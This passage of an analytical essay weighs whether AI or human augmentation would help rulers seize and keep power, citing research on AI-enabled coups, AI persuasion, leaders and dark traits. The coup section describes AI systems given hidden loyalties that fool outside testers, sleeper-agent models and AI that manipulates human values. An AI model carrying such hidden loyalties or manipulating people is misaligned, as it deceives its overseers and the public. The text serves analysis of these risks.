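He thinks people might live in luxury for a long time before anything worse happened to them. They would still be at the mercy of whoever controlled the machines. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales counts illegitimate power over people as domination even if nobody uses it.

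Oil gives a rough test of Duvenaud's idea, since a small workforce can produce enormous revenue from it. Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 and was still president more than 40 years later, after an oil boom that left most of the population poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one, so Norwegians could still vote their government out. Two countries can't settle the matter, but Norway shows that a government can stop depending on its people's labour without mistreating them.

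The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on how automation could remove the incentive to look after people, calls for AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Such tools would keep people economically necessary for longer, but they could also reduce the number of people a ruler needs for a particular job. If software had made each Stasi officer ten times as productive, 9,100 officers could have done the work of 91,000, and there would have been 81,900 fewer people who might leak the files.

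### How could AI help someone stage a coup?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account in *AI-enabled coups*. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, so most of what they describe is a forecast. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies could be at risk.

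The simplest way for a ruler to gain power with these tools is to replace people with AI systems loyal to him alone. A head of state might insist that military AI put his orders first, even when they were illegal, and competition with other countries might push an army to use robots before they had proper safeguards. Loyal systems in the civil service could censor the press and track political opponents even if the army were still human. After a coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him.

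Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell his AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the one after that. Eventually the armed forces would be using systems that appeared to obey the law but would follow his orders when he gave them. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. Those are laboratory demonstrations, and keeping a loyalty hidden through several generations of systems and a military's own tests would be much harder. But testers who were far behind the company technically might not know what to look for.

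A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself. It could use millions of copies of them to design weapons, find loopholes in the constitution or hack into military robots. The group wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine these dangers in a fictional example set in 2030. The US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a national project to build superintelligence. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers fail to detect it. The military installs these systems in its drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White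 House and declares himself head of state.

For this story to happen, one project has to pull far ahead of the others, its staff have to let Reeves replace them, the tests have to fail, and the army has to hand its weapons over to software. An elected president who openly demanded loyal military AI would need far less luck, because he could act without secrecy and might not need a technical lead. His main obstacles would be political, and some presidents have overcome such obstacles without AI.

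Several commenters on the study accepted that the danger is real but worried about how leaders would respond to it. One suggested that leaders who feared an AI-enabled coup might install their own allies at AI companies or speed up the race with China. In reply, another recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union propped up dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War. A would-be dictator could also use the fear of dictatorship to justify taking control.

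Another commenter feared hackers as much as leaders. Someone who broke into an AI company could alter the training code or impersonate a trusted official, so limiting access to a small group of trustworthy people wouldn't remove the danger. A further commenter worried most about people in other countries. If one government controlled the most powerful AI, they would have no say in how it was used, even if that government stayed perfectly democratic.

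A plotter who used AI systems to seize power could hardly ask people to check those systems, because most people would oppose his plan. He would have to trust the systems to hand power to him once they had seized it.

Rose Hadshar, one of the study's three authors, later warned that a small elite could also gain control of the most important political and economic decisions more slowly, without a deliberate grab for power. She was speaking in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. For example, a ministry might stop replacing officials who retire and leave their work to AI. The minister would then need fewer people's cooperation each year, without giving an illegal order that officials could refuse.

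### Which kinds of augmentation would help a ruler?

An obedient AI assistant could help a dictator immediately, while germline editing would take decades. A 60-year-old dictator who started an editing programme today would be in his eighties before the first children were old enough to help him, and by then they might not want to. The programme also wouldn't make him any smarter.

| Method | Who becomes more capable? | How soon would a ruler benefit? | Could one person monopolise it? | Could anyone withdraw it? |
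|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection or germline editing | Children not yet born | After 20 years or more | Difficult, if many clinics offer it | No |
| Brain treatment for adults | The patient, who could be the ruler | Perhaps within months, once someone invents one | Possibly, while few surgeons can do it | Perhaps, if it is an implant |
| Whole-brain emulation | The emulated person and whoever runs the computer | Almost at once, once it works | Yes, by keeping the only copy | Yes, but only whoever runs the computer |
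| AI assistant | Anyone with access | At once | Yes, unless others can download or build one | Yes, if it runs on the supplier's computers |
| AI workforce | Whoever gives the orders | As fast as it can replace staff | Yes, within one organisation | Only whoever controls the machines |

The magnification argument is therefore much stronger against cognitive tools than against changes to the human germline. This matters because the safety proposals rely mostly on changes to the brain. A determined state might still raise a large augmented generation in its own institutions, as Beren feared, but those people could refuse orders, leave the country or plot against the ruler.

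MIRI's plan for a team of augmented researchers is more vulnerable to misuse, because a ruler who controlled the team would have exclusive access to some of the best minds in the world. He would still have to keep them happy or frightened, as Stalin did with his physicists, which he would not have to do with an AI system.

Withdrawing access to an AI model is a limited safeguard. A company that notices a customer using its AI assistant to plan a coup can cut him off, but it can't cut off a ruler who has stolen a copy of the model and runs it on his own computers. Nor does the safeguard constrain a ruler who heads the company, because he decides who loses access.

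### What can existing tools do?

Propaganda used to need a large staff of writers and speakers, some of whom might balk at telling lies. AI can now do much of this work, and does it better than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, that tested attempts to persuade 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, then rated their agreement again.

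The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000 for the best performance. When 43 of them returned for eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points.

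The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 when slowed down. More claims were associated with more persuasion, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which would help anyone who wants to spread lies.

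In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers followed up with participants in the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and a ruler's critics might not give his chatbot that much time.

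Dictators often need people only to obey, not to agree with them. Persuasion matters more to a ruler who still has to win elections, or who wants supporters to go along with each new step. Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations might get the best systems, or, if everyone had access, the companies supplying the AI might decide which positions it argues for. The researchers also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists.

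*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether AI propaganda is more persuasive when tailored to each person's weaknesses. In one study it reviews, Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little. A ruler might therefore get most of the persuasive effect without profiling every citizen.

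Hacking tools could matter more in a coup. In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. The UK AI Security Institute had found that it could discover software weaknesses on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and its partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

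*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model like Mythos means fewer people are needed to carry out a damaging attack on a country's computer systems. It praises Glasswing for giving defenders a head start, but objects that one private company decided who could defend themselves. The post expects coup plotters to try to pressure or infiltrate whichever company controls access to the best model.

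This is evidence that a few people can control access to a powerful tool, but weaker evidence that they could use it to seize a country. Shutting down a power grid causes chaos, but a plotter would still need people to restore order and obey the new government. The most alarming possibility, in which hackers take over an army's robots, requires an army that relies on robots. Exclusive access may also be brief. According to the post, rival companies should catch up soon, and freely available models should eventually have similar abilities, which would let many more people attempt the same attacks.

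### Would opponents gain as much as the ruler?

If cognitive tools made a ruler and his opponents both ten times as capable, neither might gain an advantage. A journalist could use AI to trace a minister's bribes through thousands of company records, and an opposition party too poor to hire lawyers could use it to check leaflets for legal risks. Benson-Tilsen's hope that widely available augmentation would strengthen the law-abiding majority also applies to tools.

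But a ruler can interfere with his opponents' tools more easily than they can with his. He can order companies to hand over users' conversations. He can also block foreign services, which could leave the opposition with a chatbot that refuses to discuss strikes.

Some of his opponents' strength also comes from doing work the ruler needs, so giving both sides the same tools doesn't restore the balance if the tools can replace that work. In August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike, the strikes spread, and within weeks Poland's Communist government had agreed to allow independent trade unions. If robots had been building the ships, the government could have ignored the strike, no matter how well AI helped the workers write speeches.

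Rivals inside the government may be a greater danger to the ruler than the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. A general with his own AI adviser could plot more skilfully, so a ruler might become less secure if his whole inner circle had good tools. He would have good reason to keep the best ones for himself, and AI systems that obeyed only him would protect him from insiders. How widely the tools spread within the government may therefore matter as much as whether the public has them.

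### Would a better-informed ruler do less harm?

Some of the worst things rulers have done were partly mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. An AI system that estimated harvests from satellite images could have shown Mao Zedong that the figures were false.

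Accurate information might not have been enough to change Mao's mind about the Great Leap Forward. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to him in July 1959, Mao dismissed Peng and continued it. A ruler who punishes people for bad news can also stop consulting a machine that gives it. But even a selfish ruler usually prefers his subjects fed and working, and some rulers would listen to a machine that had no ambition to replace them.

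Better information would also prevent mistakes that bring rulers down. The adviser who could have told Mao about the famine could have told Ceaușescu about the crowd. So the same tool may reduce the harm a ruler does each year and increase the number of years he has to do it:

total harm = harm in each year × years in power

The table shows which effect is larger for a hypothetical ruler who seizes power at 50 and will die at 80 if nobody removes him first. His chance of losing power each year is 5 per cent without cognitive tools and 1 per cent with them. One unit of harm is what he does in a typical year without tools. The second row is for a ruler who never dies.

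| | No tools | Tools keep him in power longer | Tools also halve the harm he does each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler dies at 80 | 16 | 26 | 13 |
| Ruler never dies | 20 | 100 | 50 |

With these invented numbers, the tool's net effect depends on whether the ruler eventually dies. If he does, a tool that halves the yearly harm prevents more damage through better decisions than it adds by keeping him in power, but if he never dies, the harm from the longer reign outweighs that benefit. If his aims are the problem, as with a ruler who wants to exterminate a minority, better information would probably raise the yearly harm as well.

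The second row describes lock-in, in which nobody can remove a ruler or a set of values any longer. Rulers' mortality now helps prevent this, even before they die. Selectorate theory predicts supporters will start to desert a ruler who is visibly dying, because he won't be around to reward them. AI soldiers wouldn't need rewards, so they wouldn't have that reason to leave.

A ruler might escape death through whole-brain emulation, if it ever worked and the emulation kept his aims. He might also order his AI systems to keep enforcing his wishes after he died, which would take no advance in brain science. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice in North Korea, but each son could change his father's policies. An AI system that followed a dead ruler's instructions exactly might never change them. It would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and as long as people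 had to provide those, they could refuse.

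## Are more intelligent people better people, and what does power do to them?

A ruler who made himself more intelligent would be much less of a worry if the change also made him kinder. In 1945 the American army psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis held for trial at Nuremberg. Hermann Göring scored 138, which about 1 person in 180 would match or beat, and the 21 defendants averaged 128. High intelligence doesn't stop people from helping to run a genocidal state. But Gilbert had no comparison group, and clever people rise to the top of most governments, so we can't tell from his results whether intelligence makes such crimes more or less likely.

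### Why do cleverer groups cooperate more?

In the game called the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs, in points worth real money:

| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner defects |
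|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, you do better by defecting, whatever your partner does. But if you will meet again, your partner can punish you by defecting in later rounds, and you may lose far more than the two points you gained.

The researchers tested 792 students in Britain across several versions of the experiment. In the main version, students solved pattern puzzles, a standard test of reasoning, and came back two days later to play against others with similar scores. Hardly any guessed how the researchers had grouped them. After each round, a pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another, so pairings lasted four rounds on average.

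The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40 per cent. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points but disrupted a profitable arrangement. Each lapse was small, but their partners responded and the damage built up.

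This cooperation looks more like calculation than kindness. When the researchers asked whether people cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. Higher scorers were at least as quick as lower scorers to punish a partner who defected. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperation stayed low in both groups, except in one of the four higher-scoring sessions.

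The shorter game is harder because cooperating has less of an advantage over defecting. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and will then defect for good. Over an average of four rounds, cooperating earns 4 × 48 = 192 points, while defecting earns 50 + (3 × 25) = 125. Over two rounds the totals are 96 and 75, so the advantage of cooperating falls from 67 points to 21. If your partner always defects, trying to cooperate loses you 13 points in the first round. Cooperating therefore gives you a higher expected score in the longer game if you think there is at least a 16 per cent chance of a willing partner, but in the shorter game you need 38 per cent.

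Personality had a different effect. Students who scored high on agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust, at first cooperated about ten percentage points more than those who scored low, but the gap mostly disappeared with experience.

Other studies have also linked intelligence to cooperation. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones compared decades of prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found more cooperation overall when they mixed higher and lower scorers on an intelligence test than when they kept them apart. The lower scorers earned more in mixed groups, but the higher scorers earned less.

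Players cooperated less when they knew who was cleverer. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) used the same payoffs but told some players roughly how they and their partners had scored. Higher scorers cooperated less with lower scorers, who more often cooperated when their partners did not and so earned 12 points. An augmented person would similarly know that almost everyone he dealt with was less able.

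A ruler might also have less to lose than the students did. For example, if machines did the work that his subjects refused to do, he might still earn 49 points a round after cooperation broke down. Defecting over four rounds would then earn him 50 + (3 × 49) = 197 points, more than the 192 from cooperating, so greater intelligence would only help him see that defecting was better for him.

### Are clever people less likely to have dark traits?

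Dark traits are psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). The cleverest people might have more of these traits because manipulation takes skill, or less able people might turn to manipulation because they can't succeed honestly.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013), which covered all the dark traits except sadism, pooled 48 samples and found no consistent support for either idea. The correlations with intelligence ran from −0.05 to 0.03, where zero means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) pooled 143 studies and found correlations from −0.06 to 0.08. Even a correlation of 0.08 means that intelligence accounts for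 less than 1 per cent of the differences between people in a trait.

Clearer Thinking, which publishes online psychological tests and research, reports both ranges alongside its own results from 701 people. In that sample, more intelligent people were somewhat less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian. The sadism result adds to the pooled studies, which left sadism out, but it comes from one sample.

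Most researchers measure dark traits by asking people about themselves, and a clever manipulator has the motive and the ability to lie. If clever people lie more successfully, the true correlations between intelligence and dark traits could be higher than the measured ones.

If intelligence and dark traits are unrelated, about 950 people in a country of 70 million would have an IQ of 145 or more and also be in the worst 1 per cent for dark traits. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, there would be about 16,000 such people, along with nearly 1.6 million equally clever people who weren't in the worst 1 per cent. Augmentation wouldn't have made anyone's character worse, but a ruler looking for brilliant and ruthless assistants would have many more to choose from.

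### Do clever people fool themselves less?

A ruler with decent motives can still do terrible things if he believes whatever suits him. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
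|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved for only 75 per cent of those who used the cream, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. Many people notice the 223 who improved with the cream and conclude that it works. As you would expect, numerate people made this mistake less often.

The researchers showed other participants the same numbers as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. They swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer sometimes pleased liberals and sometimes conservatives. Less numerate people were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and highly numerate people were about 45 points more likely. The highly numerate people seem to have done the division only when they disliked the easy wrong answer.

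Later tests have given mixed results. They include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance, and *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, a version that Connor, Sullivan and colleagues modified for Western Europeans. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US sample.

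So it is doubtful that numerate people are *more* prone to political bias. But if there is no association, they are about as biased as everyone else, which would disappoint anyone who hopes that intelligence cures self-deception. The experiments test only a few minutes' reasoning about a table, whereas a researcher who spends years on a problem has many more chances to find a mistake, or to invent a reason for ignoring it.

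### Does it matter who the leader is?

A ruler's intelligence and character would hardly matter if economies and institutions decided everything. Comparing growth under different leaders can't settle whether leaders affect it, because a recession can also cause a coup. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, such as President Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

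"Do Leaders Matter?", by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examined 57 cases since the Second World War in which a national leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident. The paper found that economic growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies, where a leader faces fewer constraints. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year for ten years is about 16 per cent larger than it would have been at 2 per cent.

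Identifying which leaders made the difference is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders since 1950 contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Growth varies so much from year to year that luck can be mistaken for good leadership.

Jones and Olken later compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, often by chance. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. This is better evidence for the argument about rulers than the growth figures, because it concerns political freedom.

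Evidence on whether more intelligent leaders perform better is weak, partly because few leaders take IQ tests. In 2011 Timothy Besley and two colleagues used education as a proxy for intelligence in a study of more than a thousand leaders from 1875 to 2004, and found that economic growth tended to fall when a highly educated leader left office. But in 2016 Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu compared national leaders, members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors, and found that those with degrees generally performed no better than those without.

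The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton estimated the IQs of 42 American presidents from their biographies. Presidents with higher estimates tended to get higher ratings from historians, but historians may call a president brilliant because they admire what he did. Neither historians' ratings nor economic growth measures how kind a leader is, since a dictator could run an excellent economy and use the taxes to build prisons.

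### Does power corrupt, or do corrupt people seek it?

A cruel president may have been decent until he gained power, or he may have sought power because he was cruel. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by giving power to people at random.

In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues studied the effects of power with a game in which leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that paid them more but left the group with less overall. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more choice about how to pay them. In the second, with 240 participants, people who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep them from becoming corrupt as they continued to exercise power. Corruption was worst among powerful leaders with high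 testosterone, though that finding needs a larger replication.

In 2018, Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues reported three studies in which people who felt they had power over others tended to be more aggressive or exploitative, while people who felt in control of their own lives tended to be less so. The evidence was mostly correlational, so aggressive people may have been more likely to acquire power. If power and control do have these different effects, augmentation that helped people run their own lives might damage their characters less than tools for commanding others.

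A famous study that seemed to show that power corrupts people may partly reflect the kind of people who volunteered for it. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo put students in a mock prison at Stanford University, where some of those he assigned to be guards abused the prisoners. Critics later found evidence that the experimenters had encouraged the guards to be tough. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two nearly identical newspaper advertisements for a psychological study, only one of which mentioned prison life. The people who answered the prison advertisement were more aggressive, narcissistic and Machiavellian, and less empathetic, than those who answered the other.

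What a job offers also affects who wants it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in India to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher scores. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where officials have fewer chances to take bribes, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite.

Selection can have a large effect even if each step is only slightly unfair. Suppose that 1 per cent of junior officials have extreme dark traits, and that at each promotion they are twice as likely as their colleagues to succeed. After five promotions, their odds have risen by a factor of 2⁵, or 32:

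32 ÷ (32 + 99) ≈ 0.24

About 24 per cent of the people at the top now have extreme dark traits, although nobody's character has changed. If power also corrupts, the actual share will be higher.

### Why do malevolent people reach the top?

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with extreme dark traits helped cause some of history's worst catastrophes. Their main cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. All three built personality cults, and Stalin and Mao gave detailed instructions for torture. Hitler had his men film the executions of people who had plotted to kill him in 1944. According to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly.

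They think such people reach power partly because they want it so much. Narcissists and Machiavellians crave fame and influence, and in a country without the rule of law, anyone unwilling to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage. People also fail to recognise such leaders for what they are. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Churchill reportedly said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he didn't think his own view of Stalin was wrong.

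Research on psychopaths may miss the most dangerous ones, because much of it studies prisoners, who tend to be impulsive enough to get caught. Althaus and Baumann worry more about someone who is callous and manipulative but has excellent self-control. Intelligence would help such a person stay hidden. Althaus and Baumann say the danger from extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefits. They would therefore like parents to select against dark traits too, if parents ever choose their children's genes for intelligence. They also warn that a government could use the same technology to breed out rebelliousness by calling it antisocial.

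It is hard to test whether dark traits caused these atrocities. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions, and may overlook the same signs in one who did well. Critics can also argue that a lost war or a collapsing state, for example, could both produce mass killing and help ruthless people into office. Ruthless rulers and mass killing would then occur together even if the ruler's personality made little difference.

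Althaus and Baumann reply that leaders with similar beliefs and institutions have behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev inherited Stalin's party and much of his ideology, but did far less harm. This is some evidence that character matters, though both men also ruled a richer and more settled country than Stalin did, and had seen the results of his methods. Together with Jones and Olken's evidence that leaders matter most in autocracies, it makes it likely that character has some effect, but we can't infer from this how large the effect is.

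In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours thinks that work on these risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

### Can a ruler without dark traits do as much harm?

In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre urged the French National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. Less than three years later he was helping to lead the Terror, when revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. Power may have corrupted him, or he may always have been crueller than he seemed. He may also have sincerely believed that the revolution's enemies had to die so that everyone else could be free.

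In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus lists malevolent traits and fanatical ideologies as the two things that now most concern him about human character. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as being absolutely certain, dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and being willing to use any means, including brutal violence. None of these requires a person to enjoy cruelty. A fanatic might be gentle with his family and accept great personal sacrifices, so a test for dark traits could miss him.

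By the essay's count, most of the worst intentional mass killings involved fanatical ideologies. One objection in the discussion that followed was that this is true almost by definition, but rulers can also kill deliberately for land, money or personal glory. Because the count covers only intentional killings, it leaves out most famines, including those in British India, where officials' indifference and faith in free markets probably raised the death toll.

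Another critic raised the mass killing of suspected communists in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, when the army and its allies killed at least several hundred thousand people with American support. The essay's defence was that Western governments had betrayed liberal principles, which give good grounds for condemning the killings. That is fair, but many communists likewise say that Stalin betrayed communist principles. Someone whose ideology praises reason and freedom may also find it particularly hard to notice that he has become a fanatic.

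The essay's defenders accept that no single cause explains an atrocity, and in one reply to critics they give most weight to the values of whoever holds power. If they are right, a more intelligent ruler is safer only if his intelligence helps him question his ideology, and Kahan's experiments give little reason to expect that it will.

### What about people cleverer than anyone in the studies?

A random sample of 701 people would include, on average, about one with an IQ of 145 or more. Researchers would have to test about 350 million people to find a hundred with IQs of 175 or more. They can look for gifted people instead, and the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 of them since 1971. But its best-known results concern degrees, publications and patents, which are little evidence of whether the participants would make good rulers.

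Extending the measured correlations to much higher IQs is a guess. Michels's range of −0.06 to 0.08 would mean that between 0.6 and 2 per cent of people with 50 extra IQ points were as high in a dark trait as today's worst 1 per cent. With 105 extra points, the figure would be between 0.3 and 4 per cent. That range is too wide to be much use, even on the generous assumption that the relationship stays linear.

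The correlations also come from people whose intelligence comes partly from comfortable homes and good schools, as well as genes. If a kind upbringing explains why the more intelligent people in Clearer Thinking's sample were less sadistic, an augmented child raised in a state institution would not get the same benefit.

The experiments on power have a similar limit. Bendahan's leaders controlled small sums of money for an afternoon and knew they would soon be ordinary students again. Even Stalin had to worry that his colleagues might overthrow him. Nobody has yet held power that no one could take away, so we can't learn from experiments or history how a person would behave with it.

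## Are human values a more reliable guide than machine values?

In 1993 Vinge gave a reason to doubt that it is better to have a human than a machine in charge of anything important. Many people who admit that humans can be cruel and gullible still prefer a human ruler, who gets hungry, was once a child and probably loves somebody.

### Fang and talon

Vinge wrote that humans carry millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes them see competition "in a deadly light". An animal that lost a fight over food or a mate might leave no offspring, so the winners' descendants inherited a readiness to fight. He thought much of this readiness was out of date, since losers can now copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. But augmented humans would keep the old instincts and have far greater means of acting on them. Vinge suggested that a creature "built de novo", or from scratch,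 might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon".

This was speculation, and it leaves out that evolution also gave people loyalty to their friends and love for their children, since parents who ignored their babies left few descendants. A mind built from scratch would have no inherited reason to hate us or to care about us. It could still harm us while pursuing some other goal, as a company harms frogs when it drains a marsh to build a warehouse.

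Vinge's argument is about machines built from scratch, which nobody has yet made. Developers train today's language models on enormous quantities of human writing, which describes plenty of wars, frauds and feuds as well as kindness, and then reward them for scoring well on tasks. A model may pick up the habits of hungry people from this writing even though it has never been hungry itself.

### When might human values fail?

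Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may miss them at night, and someone who knows its weaknesses can design a picture to fool it. Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to think human values are free of similar faults. Even an AI trying to help might give people power faster than they could develop morally. It might offer pleasures more addictive than any video game, or sincerely make an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument.

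In another discussion, a critic argued that instincts are a safety check on reasoning. Someone whose grand theory of society implies he should kill a whole class of people should listen to the feeling that killing them is wrong.

Dai replied that we can't trust our instincts far outside the conditions that shaped them. He imagined a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. May the player switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, if nobody will ever resume it? What if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Our instincts developed among people and animals that nobody could save or copy, so they offer little guidance. Leaving the game running forever isn't a safe answer either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

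Dai later agreed that instinct and reasoning should check each other. That is good advice for someone who might become another Robespierre, but it doesn't help in the case of the computer game, where both instinct and reasoning may be unreliable.

Other people's AI systems may also attack our values on purpose. Dai thinks the attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure success. They can check whether the target has accepted the new belief or started sending money, so an AI can learn manipulation by trial and error. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Refusing all contact with other people would keep manipulators out, but also cut off friends who might change our minds for good reasons.

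In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, which supports part of this worry. But the effects mostly faded within months, and changing someone's opinion about a policy is much easier than changing what they care about most.

A good defence may require metaphilosophy, the study of how to answer philosophical questions and how to tell when an answer is right. *Wei Dai's Shortform* warns that solving metaphilosophy could take several decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a related worry. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give us.

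Although Dai has little faith in human values, he favours pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence over handing control to machines. He hopes enhanced humans would solve metaphilosophy and the other problems of AI safety, then either leave the remaining philosophy to a superintelligence or decide what else to do. He expects AI to be unusually bad at philosophy because its training needs either a great deal of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy provides neither. A test can show within seconds whether code runs, but philosophers still disagree about free will after more than two thousand years. AI might even set philosophy back by making bad ideas sound convincing.

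He wants the pause now rather than when AI is capable enough to help. If governments pause once, they will have the institutions and the precedent to do it again.

His plan still relies on people whose values might fail in the ways he describes. They would do research rather than rule, which reduces the danger. Some humans also seem to have made progress in philosophy. But he thinks humans are now terrible at strategy and philosophy, so enhancement would have to improve them a great deal.

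### What would make values reliable?

Values can't be checked against a known standard the way a bathroom scale can be checked with a known weight. People who call human values more reliable than a machine's may therefore be judging them by quite different standards.

One possible standard is that values are reliable if they match what people approve of now, and a machine could easily meet that standard better than a human. If the public splits 70 to 30 on each of a hundred moral questions, a randomly chosen citizen will agree with the majority on about 70 of them, while an AI with good opinion polls could agree on nearly all. Developers already train AI systems partly by asking people which answers they prefer. But by this standard, someone who opposed slavery in ancient Rome had unreliable values. A machine that manipulates people into approving of whatever it does would also count as perfectly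 reliable.

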